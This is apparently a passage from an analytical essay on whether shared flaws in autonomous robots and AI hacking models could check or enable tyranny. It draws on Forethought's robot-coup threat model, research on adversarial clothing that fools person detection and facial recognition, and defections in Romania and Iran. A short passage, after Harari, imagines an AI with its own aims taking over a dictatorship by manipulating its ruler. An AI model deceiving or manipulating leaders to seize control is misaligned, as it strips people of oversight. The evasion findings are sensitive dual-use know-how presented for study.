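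A second supplier protects the government against this attack only if its robots are hard to crash as well as hard to capture. Suppose a force has 5,000 robots from each of two suppliers, built to different designs. A plotter who can seize one design still faces 5,000 opponents. If the plotter can also crash the other design, the seized robots face no opposition.

Forethought accepts that today's military systems are not autonomous or common enough for such a coup. Its argument also depends heavily on one group having a large lead. If several companies and governments have similar hacking models, someone else is likely to find and fix the same vulnerabilities. The claim that systems share vulnerabilities is easier to accept, because programs written by different AI models already fail together more often than chance, and suppliers often build on the same open-source code.

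The report proposes several remedies:

- Governments should buy military systems from several suppliers, and those suppliers should use AI from different projects. Otherwise three manufacturers might rely on one model and share its mistakes.
- Before powerful hacking models spread widely, the people who protect critical systems should use them to find and repair flaws, with several parties watching to make sure that nobody keeps a flaw for later.
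- AI companies and governments should record and review any use of these models for attack.
- No single person should be able to command enough robots for a coup. Orders could pass through human officers who each control a small group, or need approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto them.
- Autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI model behaving as intended.

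More tentatively, Forethought suggests a rule that autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens.

These proposals are meant for democracies. A dictator would have good reasons to adopt the first two, which make the force harder to steal, and to ignore the rest, which limit the person in charge.

### Whether Mythos strengthens the argument

A year after Forethought's report, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Some commentators saw this as the start of the exclusive access the report had warned about. They argued that such a model reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment. They also objected that a private company was deciding which organisations could protect themselves first. Someone at one of those organisations could find a serious flaw and sell it instead of reporting it.

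The case partly supports the third step of Forethought's argument. For a time, a few organisations had a model that was better at building exploits than any the public could use. But the seven-month lead Epoch AI estimated is well short of the overwhelming superiority the argument requires. Anthropic's programme also resembles one of Forethought's remedies, because it gave the model to defenders first. Mythos has no bearing on the first two steps, which concern how many autonomous weapons armies deploy and who designs them.

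The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that concentrated power could make a dictatorship easier for an AI to take over than a democracy. The AI might need to win over only one suspicious ruler, rather than manipulate courts, legislators, journalists and many others. Harari compares such a ruler to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for information about the outside world.

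Harari writes about an AI with its own aims, but his reasoning also applies to a human plotter who controls a ruler's AI adviser. If the robots obey only the ruler, a plotter who can convince the ruler that a loyal general is a traitor does not need to exploit a flaw in them. No AI has captured a government in this way, and dictators have long protected themselves by consulting several advisers who distrust one another. That protection would be weaker if all the advisers used the same model.

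### Open-weight models and the six-month delay

Dissidents may get some help from open-weight models, which anyone can download. A group can run one on its own computers without an account, and no company can see or refuse its requests. This matters to people who could go to prison for asking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measures how far they trail the best closed models in hacking ability.

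Six or seven months may be long enough for a careful owner to repair most of the flaws that new models can find. Suppose a robot's software has 100 flaws, and the owner finds 85 of them with a new closed model on the day it appears. Dissidents get an equally good open-weight model six and a half months later. If the owner repairs flaws at a steady rate with an average delay of one month, almost all 85 will be gone by then. If the average delay is a year, about 49 will remain.

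Dissidents need to find only one of the 15 flaws that the owner's search missed, but if they search with a similar model, it would probably miss most of them too. By then the owner could also be searching with a closed model six months newer than the dissidents' model.

This advantage assumes that the owner can use the best closed models. Their makers are mostly American companies, which might refuse to serve a government like Lukashenko's or be required to refuse. Such a regime would depend on the same open-weight models as its opponents and would have no head start, though it would still have its robots' original code. Its dissidents abroad might even have access to better models than it does, within the limits the companies set.

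Slow repairs would matter more than any of this. The Belarusian railway was still running Windows XP in 2022, eight years after Microsoft ended general support for it, and hackers got in without needing a new AI model. An open-weight model would help dissidents a great deal against an automated force whose owner maintained it as badly. It would also help a disloyal officer who already had a password and wanted to command the robots rather than stop them.

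## Fooling person detection and facial recognition

Researchers have made clothes that exploit weaknesses in machine vision to hide people from a particular detector most of the time, but the clothes are usually much less effective against detectors their designers did not have access to. They protect only the people who wear them, and an armed robot that cannot detect someone may be more dangerous to that person than one that can.

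### How software finds people and matches faces

A detector is a program that finds objects in a picture and labels them. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how one detector, YOLOv2, works. YOLOv2 divides the picture into a grid and makes five guesses for each cell. Each guess has a box, a probability that the box contains an object, and a score for every kind of object the detector can label, such as a person or a bus. If the scores for a person are above a set threshold, the detector reports a person. Faster R-CNN, another common detector, first picks out boxes that may contain an object and then classifies their contents.

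A detector may draw hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes around the same person, then keep the box with the highest score and discard the others. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) points out that this makes people hard to hide. If a pattern spoils the best box, the detector uses the next best, so the pattern has to lower the scores of all the boxes.

Facial recognition starts after a detector has found a face. The recognizer typically converts the face into a list of numbers, which is similar for different photographs of the same person, and compares it with the lists for stored photographs. If the closest list is similar enough, the recognizer reports a match. Someone can therefore avoid being identified by hiding their face from the detector, by making the numbers unlike those for their own stored photographs, or by making them resemble someone else's.

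A pattern can have a large effect because the software adds up evidence from many pixels. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. Changing every pixel by 0.02 at random would typically move the score by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. Changing each pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score would reduce it by 2, a hundred times as much. Real detectors are more complicated, but a computer can still work out which changes lower the score.

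These changes can be too small to see in a digital photograph. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a recognizer by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. But printing and scanning a pattern altered its pixels by an average of 22.9, which would drown out such a small change. Patterns that people wear therefore have to be much bolder, which makes them visible to other people.

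### Why a pattern may work on a model its designer never saw

A transferable attack is an input designed to fool one model that also fools others its designer has not seen. Models trained on similar pictures often learn to rely on similar features, so a pattern that hides a person from one may hide the person from another. Similar design also helps attacks transfer. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks transferred between models with similar architectures even when the models did different jobs. The most important shared part was the backbone, which turns a picture into the features the rest of the model uses.

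Without a copy of the police's model, a ruler's opponents would have to design a pattern on a different model and rely on it transferring. If they captured one robot, they could design a pattern on its model and expect it to work on every other robot with the same model and cameras. Buying vision models from several companies would give the ruler some protection, but only to the extent that patterns designed on one model fail on the others.

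### The first experiments, 2016 to 2019

Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames and wore them to try to fool two face recognizers whose inner workings they knew. One could identify 10 people and the other 143. Three wearers avoided recognition in 80 to 100% of images. The wearer with the lowest rate needed larger frames, probably because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training photographs.

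Impersonating a specific person was harder. In four of six attempts, the recognizer identified the wearer as the target in at least 88% of images, but in the other two it did so in only about 16%. One 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of images, but in only 48% when a match required at least 85% confidence.

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial recognizer, without knowing how it worked. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each. They altered digital images, and nobody wore the glasses. The attack also depended on being able to query Face++ repeatedly, and a protester would not have that access to a police recognizer.

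Thys and colleagues targeted the detection of whole bodies rather than faces. They designed a patch about 40 centimetres square to hide the person holding it from YOLOv2. When they added it to digital photographs, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87%, so the effect did not come mainly from covering part of the body. A printed version also worked on video, though the holder had to keep it in the right position.

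A shirt bends as its wearer moves, which distorts the pattern printed on it. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), by Kaidi Xu and colleagues, accounted for this and measured how often the detector missed the wearer on video. Wu and colleagues photographed posters at 15 locations and shirts at 10, then tested several detectors on the photographs.

| Experiment | On the model attacked | On unseen models | Outdoors, and by angle and distance |
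|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames | 80 to 100% of images avoided recognition | Four impersonations on Face++, with queries and digital images only | Not tested outdoors; one fixed distance, with slight changes of pose |
| Hand-held patch | People found fell from 100% to 26%, on digital images | Poor transfer to Faster R-CNN | Worked on video, with no success rates by angle or distance |
| Xu's T-shirt | Missed in 57% of video frames | 10 to 13%, on digital images | 47% outdoors; worked well up to 20 degrees and 4 metres, much worse at 30 degrees or beyond 7 metres |
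| Wu's shirts | About 50% of photographs | Poor transfer | Ten locations, two distances, front and back, combined in one result |

The two clothing studies seem to disagree about transfer in digital images. Wu and colleagues found that a pattern designed for YOLOv2 cut the average precision of one version of Faster R-CNN, which reflects both missed people and false detections, from about 82 to 22 out of 100. But a plain grey patch cut it to 50, so more than half of the drop came from covering the body. Average precision also includes a detector's less confident guesses, whereas Xu and colleagues counted only detections above one confidence threshold. The shirts that Wu and colleagues printed, however, transferred poorly.

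They also held their best poster upside down, and it worked much less well. This suggests that the pattern exploited something specific the detector had learned, and that a strange or busy design is not enough to fool it.

### Clothes against newer detectors

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, tested several older patterns on versions of YOLO released from 2023 to 2025. With the two oldest patterns, one of them for a T-shirt, these versions still found 92 to 97% of people. Their own new pattern, also designed on the 2017 version, worked much better against the 2023 and 2024 versions, which found 64% and 67% of people, but the 2025 version found 92%. They used the smallest model of each version and say that larger models are generally harder to fool.

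Patterns designed to fool one type of detector varied in how well they worked on others. A pattern designed for one version of YOLO hid people from an older version 87% of the time, but patterns designed for YOLO worked on Faster R-CNN only 4 to 30% of the time. Patterns designed for D-DETR worked on YOLO about 74% of the time, while YOLO patterns worked on D-DETR 16 to 62% of the time. Opponents who didn't know which type of detector the robots used would therefore have trouble predicting whether a pattern would work.

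Huang and colleagues also made real clothes and filmed them with a Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. The detector they had designed the clothes to fool found people in ordinary clothes in every frame, but people wearing the designed clothes in only 9% of frames when standing and 36% when walking. This is far better than the T-shirt of 2019. The figures somewhat exaggerate how well the clothes hide people, though, because they count a detection as a failure if the box overlapped the person by half or less, even though a robot could still use such a box to detect that somebody was there.

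A robot also sees many frames and may need to detect a person in only one of them. If detections were independent between frames, a person detected in 36% of frames would go undetected for ten frames in a row only about 1% of the time. In reality, misses come in runs, and in a simulated junction the longest run on YOLOv2 was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29. At the camera's 25 frames a second, 11 frames last less than half a second.

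Whether a robot can keep following someone after a glimpse depends on its tracking software. With one tracker that relies on repeated detections, the clothes increased the longest gap from 10 frames to 74, or about three seconds. Another tracker stores the target's appearance and doesn't need to detect a person again. The clothes raised its failure rate only from 4.6% to 6.2%, so a robot using it could probably keep following the wearer after detecting them once.

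### Thermal cameras, radar and depth

A ruler who adds thermal cameras may still fail to detect people whose clothes fool ordinary ones. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothes that fool both kinds of camera. Five volunteers wore them indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and seen from every side. The detectors missed them 71% of the time on average, compared with 9 to 20% for people in ordinary clothes. In digital tests the figure was 99.6%, so the method worked much less well on real clothing.

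Transfer again depended on which detectors the designers had access to. Patterns made for a single detector that combines the two kinds of picture worked at most 1% of the time on a system that examined each kind separately. Zhu and colleagues designed a pattern using several systems, and it worked 76 to 99% of the time on four detectors they had not used in the design. That is the best transfer result among these studies, but the tests used digital images, and the design had included detectors of the same general types as those four.

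*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that clothes designed to fool thermal cameras work poorly if the wearer is far away or if something covers much of the pattern. In a dense crowd, other people would often cover it.

A pattern on a shirt does not change how far away the wearer is, so depth sensing could make a robot harder to fool, but an added sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and Nguyen, 2026) showed this by simulating attacks on five driving systems that combine a camera with radar. Moderate changes to the camera picture made the systems much worse at detecting objects and estimating depth. The attacks used altered recordings, not people in special clothes, so they are weak evidence of how often a wearer could escape detection.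 To reduce this weakness, a robot could treat a solid object on its radar as a possible person whatever the camera reports.

So a good design can now fool a known detector that uses one or two kinds of camera, and sometimes related detectors too. None of these experiments tested clothes against a working police robot whose software the designers had never seen.

### Commercial recognizers and cloaked photographs

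Attacks designed on one face recognizer have fooled others outside the laboratory too. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a forehead patch by querying one recognizer about 10,000 times. The patch also fooled FaceNet, which they had not queried. However, FaceNet dates from 2015, and a police officer could easily notice a patch on someone's forehead.

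Other tools change people's photographs instead of their appearance. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a program that adds tiny changes, called cloaks, to photographs before their owner posts them. A recognizer trained on the cloaked photographs learns the wrong features for that person and should fail to recognize their real face. In the first tests, the cloaks worked every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

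People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021, according to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. The paper explains that users of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, don't know which recognizer will process their photographs, so both tools depend on transfer, meaning that changes made to fool one model must also fool others. The recognizer's owner can also keep a copied photograph, which can no longer be changed, and wait for a better model. A later revision of *Ulixes* (2020), a paper about another protective tool, describes research in which this waiting defeated both Fawkes and LowKey, and warns that such tools can give a false sense of security.

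Newer work supports the warning. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) rebuilt faces from the lists of numbers that a recognizer had made from cloaked photographs. Another recognizer often matched the rebuilt faces to the real people.

Laboratory tests may also have exaggerated how well altered photographs fool facial recognition. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested several attacks after processing the photographs as real systems do before recognition. One attack lost 90 to 98% of its measured protection on three modern recognizers, compared with 56% on four older ones. It scored 72% by the usual laboratory method but 13% on Face++ and 8% on Amazon's Rekognition. The gap varied widely between attacks. In one case the usual method overstated protection on a commercial service by only about a tenth, so some alterations still work.

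Cloaking has a more basic weakness against a government, which already has uncloaked passport and licence photographs. Even if a protester cloaked every holiday photograph, the government could still recognise them from their passport photograph. The early tests of Fawkes did not cover this case, because they gave the commercial services only cloaked pictures of each user.

### Umbrellas, masks and face paint

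Anastasopoulos and Lian report that protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, while some Russian activists wore makeup designed to confuse facial recognition. Umbrellas have an advantage over the patterns above because they block the view whichever model is in use, and a later model cannot recover a face that the camera never recorded. A mask works in the same way but leaves the eyes and forehead visible. A laser pointer interferes with the camera itself for as long as someone keeps it on target.

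Makeup that fools facial recognition can stop working when the software changes. Sharif and colleagues describe an early attempt by the artist Adam Harvey, who designed makeup and hairstyles by studying the Viola-Jones face detector. That detector compares light and dark areas in a series of simple tests, while many newer ones use neural networks, so makeup that fools it may not fool them. Anastasopoulos and Lian give no figures for how often the Russian makeup worked, and it may have been more useful for drawing attention to the cameras than for avoiding them.

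Another Russian, Nikolay Glukhin, went to court after the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified him following his solo demonstration in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court in 2022, so the ruling is more useful to people in other European countries.

Simple coverings also work best when many people use them. Police learn nothing about a person from an umbrella when 50,000 people are carrying them in the rain, but a rare printed pattern worn by only 50 people in a city gives police a reason to stop them. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu et al., 2023) notes that earlier clothes designed to evade detection either worked only from some angles or looked very conspicuous. The paper's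 own version resembled ordinary camouflage, which is less strange but would still be noticed at a protest.

Software can look for the patterns too. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a detection program flagged one older pattern in 378 of 525 photographs and another in 352, but it flagged the pattern they had designed themselves in only one. An owner could also compare two models or sensors and investigate when they disagree. If a thermal camera shows a warm body where the ordinary camera finds nobody, that is a good reason to check again.

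A government can also ban coverings, as Hong Kong's did in October 2019 when it prohibited masks at protests. Such a ban would suit an automated force, because a robot could detain people for wearing masks without identifying them, and recognising a mask is much easier than recognising a face.

Even a perfect mask leaves other ways to identify someone, such as a phone, a travel card or the way they walk. Suppose the police have a 30% chance of identifying a protester by face, 30% by phone and 30% by gait, and these chances are independent. Together, the three methods identify 66% of protesters. A mask that cuts the chance of identification by face to 5% lowers the total only to 53%. Leaving the phone at home as well would lower it to about 34%.

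### Whether evasion restrains a ruler

Evasion can matter a great deal to one person, such as an organiser who has to pass a checkpoint. But it is a much weaker check on a ruler than an exploit that stops the robots, because it leaves every robot working. If 2,000 people in a crowd of 200,000 became invisible to the robots, the other 198,000 would still be visible. The robots could also clear a square without detecting anyone individually, by advancing in a line or releasing tear gas.

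If almost everyone in the crowd wore clothes that fooled person detection, the robots might not register anyone in the square. That would come closer to disabling them, but it would take 200,000 sets of clothes, and the police would probably get a set before the protest. The ruler could also use other sensors or send human officers until engineers had retrained the robots' model.

People standing in a square that looks empty to the robots would also be in danger. A robot that stops for pedestrians may drive into someone it doesn't detect, and one that holds fire when a bystander is behind its target has to detect the bystander first. With the detector and clothes that Huang and colleagues tested, a robot would miss a standing wearer in 91% of frames. Clothes that protect people from being targeted could therefore make them more likely to be killed by accident.

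The robot might also mistake the wearer for something else. Some of Thys and colleagues' patches made YOLOv2 label a person as a teddy bear, because the easiest way to lower the "person" score was to raise the score for another object. If a robot's model also detects weapons, a pattern could make it report a weapon that isn't there, and a designer who had tested the pattern only on a different model would have no warning.

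Fooling a recognizer can put other people at risk. Sharif and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the recognizer named anyone except the person wearing the glasses. They note that people who want privacy may prefer to avoid face detection, so that nobody else gets blamed. A strict confidence threshold would reject many false matches, but with a loose one, an automated force could mistake a protester wearing the glasses for someone who was never at the protest and send an armed robot to that person's home.

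## Whether a regime falls when its machines stop

An outage brings down a ruler only if opponents use it before the machines recover and no other armed group takes the machines' place. Protesters are much more likely to win when soldiers refuse orders, but most of the differences between a crashed robot and a soldier who refuses help the ruler. A ruler who expects outages can also prepare for them, and some of those preparations would put civilians in more danger.

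### From an outage to a better government

For an outage to lead to a better government, five conditions have to hold:

1. The outage is wide enough. If 7,000 of 10,000 robots stop, the other 3,000 may still be able to hold the capital.
2. Opponents learn of it in time.
3. They act before the machines recover, which may take hours or days.
4. No other armed group fills the gap, such as a loyal guard, a militia or part of the army.
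5. What follows is better than the old regime.

A communications blackout can make the second condition hard to meet. On the evening of 8 January 2026, during mass protests, Iran's government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), people then did not know how much violence was happening elsewhere in the country. In a similar blackout, protesters might see the robots on their own street stop without knowing whether those around the presidential palace had stopped too.

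The fourth condition can fail even if the ruler has no reserves, because the army may take power for itself. Neu (2021) analysed civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011 and advises activists to watch for a coup, especially where the army has power and privileges.

Suppose an outage has a 50% chance of being wide enough. If it is, opponents have a 70% chance of learning of it in time, and if they do, a 40% chance of acting before the machines recover. If they act in time, suppose there is a 30% chance that no other armed group fills the gap. The regime would then fall in 4.2% of outages. If half of those falls lead to a better government, the chance that an outage leads to one is 2.1%.

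These probabilities are invented, but they show how much each condition matters. If opponents were certain to learn of the outage, that change alone would raise the chance of the regime falling only from 4.2% to 6%. The chance would instead rise to 8.4% if the outage were certain to be wide enough, to 10.5% if opponents were certain to act in time, and to 14% if there were no other armed group. This last condition has the largest effect, and it is also the one the ruler can most easily influence, by keeping some armed people in reserve.

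Timing can matter about as much. If a large protest is already under way when the machines stop, the chance that opponents learn of the outage might rise to 95%, and the chance that they act in time to 80%. The table shows the effect, assuming that without a reserve there is an 80% chance that nobody takes over from the machines.

| | Outage on an ordinary day | Outage during a mass protest |
|---|---|---|
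| Ruler has an armed reserve | 4% | 11% |
| Ruler has no reserve | 11% | 30% |

Even in the case most favourable to its opponents, the regime survives more often than it falls. Opponents who can choose when to use their exploit should wait for a protest, but the exploit may stop working while they wait.

### What research on defection shows

The best evidence that a regime may fall when its force stops obeying comes from human soldiers and police. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counted a defection only when there was a large-scale, systematic breakdown in carrying out the regime's orders. A robot force that crashed would fit that description, though the study's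 evidence comes from human forces.

Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, Stephan and Chenoweth found that defections multiplied the odds of success versus failure by 46. Leaving partial successes aside, that would raise a 50% chance of success to about 98%. For violent campaigns, the effect was not statistically significant.

The study could not show that defections caused the successes. It recorded whether soldiers defected before a campaign ended, but not when, and some may have changed sides because the protesters were already winning. Defections also occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians such as officials may have withdrawn their support while the security forces stayed loyal. Opponents of an automated force could still win this way even if all the robots kept working, as long as the ruler needed human officials.

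Later research has examined what soldiers do when they stop obeying. *Disaggregating Defection* argues that earlier results were mixed partly because researchers had grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. It finds that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to cause large shifts of loyalty, but only of certain kinds. In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) count as defectors soldiers who stand by and ignore orders to repress. They also note that brutal repression can end a nonviolent campaign quickly.

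A soldier who stands by is the closest human equivalent of a stopped robot. But because that soldier could shoot and has chosen not to, other soldiers may conclude that the ruler is losing, which they could not infer from a robot crashing.

### Romania in 1989 and Iran in 2026

In December 1989, Romanian soldiers shot protesters in the city of Timișoara on the orders of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the country's communist ruler. Protests spread to Bucharest. On 22 December, after news of the defence minister's death, the army changed sides and Ceaușescu fled by helicopter. Soldiers captured him, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on 25 December.

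The violence continued after the army changed sides. More than 1,000 people died in the revolution, most of them after Ceaușescu fled, as soldiers and armed civilians fired at real and imagined loyalists. Ion Iliescu, a former senior communist, then took power and won an election in 1990. Romania eventually became a much freer country, but its first new government included many people from the old one.

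Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025 over the economy and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January, crowds surrounded government buildings, attacked police stations and tried to enter the Interior Ministry, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Cele 48 de ore în care soarta Iranului a atârnat* (2026), a Romanian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal reconstruction. A trader in Isfahan prepared screws to puncture the tyres of security vehicles. The uprising came close to succeeding, according to the original article, *The 48 Hours When Iran's Future Hung in the Balance* (2026).

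The killing began on the night of 8 January, although a painter in Tehran recalled that protesters controlled the street that day and that the massacre came on the 9th. *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (Saberi, 2026) quotes a doctor who counted more than 200 dead in six hospitals by the morning of the 9th. That day, Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to act "without any restraint".

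The government put the number of dead at 3,117. PRO TV Chișinău reports that Human Rights Activists in Iran has documented at least 7,068. In February the group's news agency, HRANA, was reviewing 11,744 more deaths. The estimate of over 30,000 that Anastasopoulos and Lian mention is possible but well above the number of documented cases.

Saberi also exchanged handwritten messages with an officer in the riot police, a member of the Kurdish minority. On 7 January the officer wrote that he strongly opposed using deadly force and that every officer at his station believed the regime was collapsing, but that his commanders would kill him if he disobeyed. This is one man's account, but it shows why officers who privately doubt the regime may still obey. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* found few credible signs of high-level defections.

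Iran is strong evidence against assuming that human enforcers will refuse to carry out a massacre. It is also the best case for the argument that shared flaws in robots are a check on tyranny. Crowds were already in the streets on 8 January, so if the regime had relied entirely on robots and they had stopped that evening, it might well have fallen. But the regime actually had the Revolutionary Guards, a force created to protect it, and their volunteer militia, the Basij. If it had added robots to these forces and then lost the robots, it would still have had many people willing to shoot.

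### When bombs disabled the enforcers

The American and Israeli air strikes that began on 28 February, seven weeks after the massacre, were close to a test of the hopeful argument. They hit the Guards, the Basij and the police, and both countries' leaders urged Iranians to take over their government. Asadzade (2026), in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, found no significant reports of anti-government demonstrations or of defections from the Guards in the following weeks. Government supporters held rallies every day instead, even though the strikes had killed the supreme leader.

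The strikes did hurt the enforcers. In mid-April the riot officer told Saberi that a new superior arrived and vanished every week, that many colleagues were dead, and that hardly anyone remained on the bases. Officers had spread out to places such as hospitals and shopping centres. The force was weaker but still present. Izadi (2026) even argues that the Guards were becoming more entrenched in politics despite losing many senior leaders.

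Asadzade thinks the bombing made people put their safety first and fear that foreigners would break up the country, so that even some women who had protested against the regime attended its rallies. Opponents who used a software outage to stop robots without hurting anyone would avoid much of this reaction, unless people believed that a foreign state was responsible. The massacre had also left many protesters dead, in prison or afraid. The Iranian case is therefore evidence that damaging a force may not start an uprising, but not that an outage during the January protests would have failed.

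### How a crashed robot differs from a soldier who refuses

Soldiers who refuse an order usually object to that particular order. Saberi's officer was willing to police the streets for a salary but did not want to kill protesters. An exploit works equally well whatever the robots are doing. Opponents of the regime could use it to stop robots from firing on a crowd, but a militia could also use it to disable robots that are protecting a polling station.

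Human forces also sometimes refuse orders unjustly. Soldiers have ignored elected governments, and police have stood by while mobs attacked minorities. But one small group can rarely stop a human force for a bad reason, because many other people would have to agree.

Soldiers who change sides can also protect the people they refused to shoot. They bring weapons, vehicles and radios, and the threat that they will fight back may stop other units from attacking. Protecting the crowd can mean deadly fighting, as in Romania. In Iran, regular soldiers who joined the opposition would probably have had to fight the Guards, according to Iran International, a news channel critical of the regime. A robot that has stopped can't protect the crowd from a militia loyal to the ruler that arrives an hour later.

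Refusal can spread among soldiers in a way that a crash usually cannot spread among robots. Suppose that in a unit of 100 soldiers, five will refuse orders whatever the others do, 20 more will refuse once they see five do so, and the other 75 once they see 25. All 100 refuse. But if one of the first five is on leave, only four refuse. Small differences can therefore decide whether an army collapses, which makes revolutions hard to predict. Stopping five robots normally leaves the other 95 working. An exploit that spreads from robot to robot, like the one that affected Unitree's machines, is an exception.

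Soldiers who have openly refused an order also find it hard to go back. They may face execution if the ruler survives, so they have a strong reason to make sure the ruler falls. A robot goes back to work as soon as someone restores its software, and its cameras may have recorded who came out to celebrate. People who expect the robots back by morning may therefore stay at home, which makes a the outage less effective. Iranians had good reason to fear reprisals, since one human rights organisation estimated that the authorities had arrested over 50,000 people by mid-February.

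### Whether fear of an outage restrains a ruler

The check argument also assumes that a ruler who knows the force could stop working will show restraint. This requires the ruler to worry about undiscovered flaws, since engineers will repair any they know about. Demonstrating a secret exploit would make opponents' threat believable, but it would also help the ruler's engineers find the flaw.

Some rulers make concessions when they feel insecure. A day after the Iranian protests began, President Masoud Pezeshkian called for listening to the protesters and asked the interior minister to talk with their representatives. But by 3 January the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was calling for "rioters" to be put in their place. On 7 January, Saberi's officer predicted that his superiors would be more likely to order him to shoot to kill if they thought the regime might collapse. The order to act without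 restraint came on 9 January.

A ruler who doubts the robots will work might follow the same logic and attack protests while they are still small. Suppose the robots can disperse 1,000 people even if half the robots fail, but can disperse 100,000 only if nearly all of them work. The ruler's safest course is then to break up every gathering before it grows. Shared flaws would make this ruler more violent early on, even if the robots never failed.

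Human reserves are another precaution. In the example above, an armed reserve lowers from 11% to 4% the chance that an outage on an ordinary day topples the regime. Anonymous officials quoted by the Long War Journal (2026) said that Khamenei kept in closer contact with the Guards than with the army or police because he thought the Guards were almost certain not to defect. A regime can also call on civilian supporters. Kadivar (2026), in *Why the Iranian Regime Owns the Streets*, describes pro-government rallies as a critical and underappreciated source of the Iranian government's strength.

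The argument that shared flaws check tyranny is stronger when it relies on reserves rather than hackers. A ruler who keeps 5,000 armed people in case the robots fail must pay them and worry about whether they will obey. Fear of a shared flaw would therefore keep the ruler partly dependent on people, even if nobody ever exploited the flaw. The effect is limited, because the ruler needs far fewer people than before and can choose the most loyal. The ruler would also call them out only in an emergency, when refusing would be most dangerous for them.

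Several rival robot systems would make a complete outage less likely. Dividing power among human forces can help or hurt a ruler. Peace Science Digest, summarising a study by Dworschak (2020), reports that in an average country, the likelihood of defection in a given year of an opposition campaign is 76% when security forces are minimally specialised by task and 14% when they are moderately specialised. But Dahl's *Military Defection* (2016) finds that defection is more likely where rulers have used a broad set of measures to protect themselves from their own forces. Neu (2018) explains that promoting officers for loyalty and setting units against one another can weaken an army and make it resentful.

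Robots do not resent rivals or want promotion, so a ruler may be able to divide an automated force into several rival ones with less of the discontent that makes dividing an army risky. The people who run each system might still resent one another, but there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers in a divided army.

The most dangerous precaution would be to give the robots standing orders to carry out when they lose contact with headquarters, such as clearing every public square or shooting anyone who approaches the palace. Jamming their radios would then start an attack instead of stopping one, and an accidental network failure could do the same.

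A ruler might accept this risk because cutting communications, as Iran did on 8 January, could also cut off robots that use the public mobile network, just when the ruler needs them most. A separate network would be a safer solution, but it would cost more and could also fail. Standing orders would not help against an exploit that crashed the robots. They would mainly keep the robots operating during jamming and server failures, which would protect the ruler but endanger civilians.

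### Whether advanced AI could make a regime last

A ruler might take all these precautions and also use much better AI. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, considers whether a totalitarian regime could then last for millennia. Past regimes have ended because of foreign enemies, resistance at home, or a change of direction after a leader died or stepped down. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 76.

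AI could weaken all three threats. A large technological lead could let one state dominate its rivals. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could crush resistance before it grew. A dictator could also instruct an AI system to keep running the state after the dictator's death, with error correction to keep its goals from changing. 80,000 Hours still puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. The estimate is for a regime that also dominates much of the world, so a very long dictatorship in a single country should be more likely.

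The best reply is that such a regime could look stronger than it is. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", named after a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People obey an AI system partly because they believe it sees everything. They hide their real opinions, so the ruler also underestimates how many oppose the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that once people see the system make obvious mistakes, their fear can quickly turn to anger.

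This argument is persuasive for surveillance, which often works by making people censor themselves, but less so for armed robots, which can hurt people who aren't fooled by them. Iranian protesters were shot even after they lost their fear of the cameras.

Shared flaws give a different reason to doubt that such a regime could last. Suppose the whole force fails once every 27 years on average, as in the earlier example where a common cause accounted for a tenth of each robot's failure risk. Such an outage is certainly wide enough, so if the other probabilities for an ordinary day hold, each one has an 8.4% chance of toppling the regime. The chance that the regime falls this way is about 6% over 20 years, 26% over a century and 95% over a thousand years.

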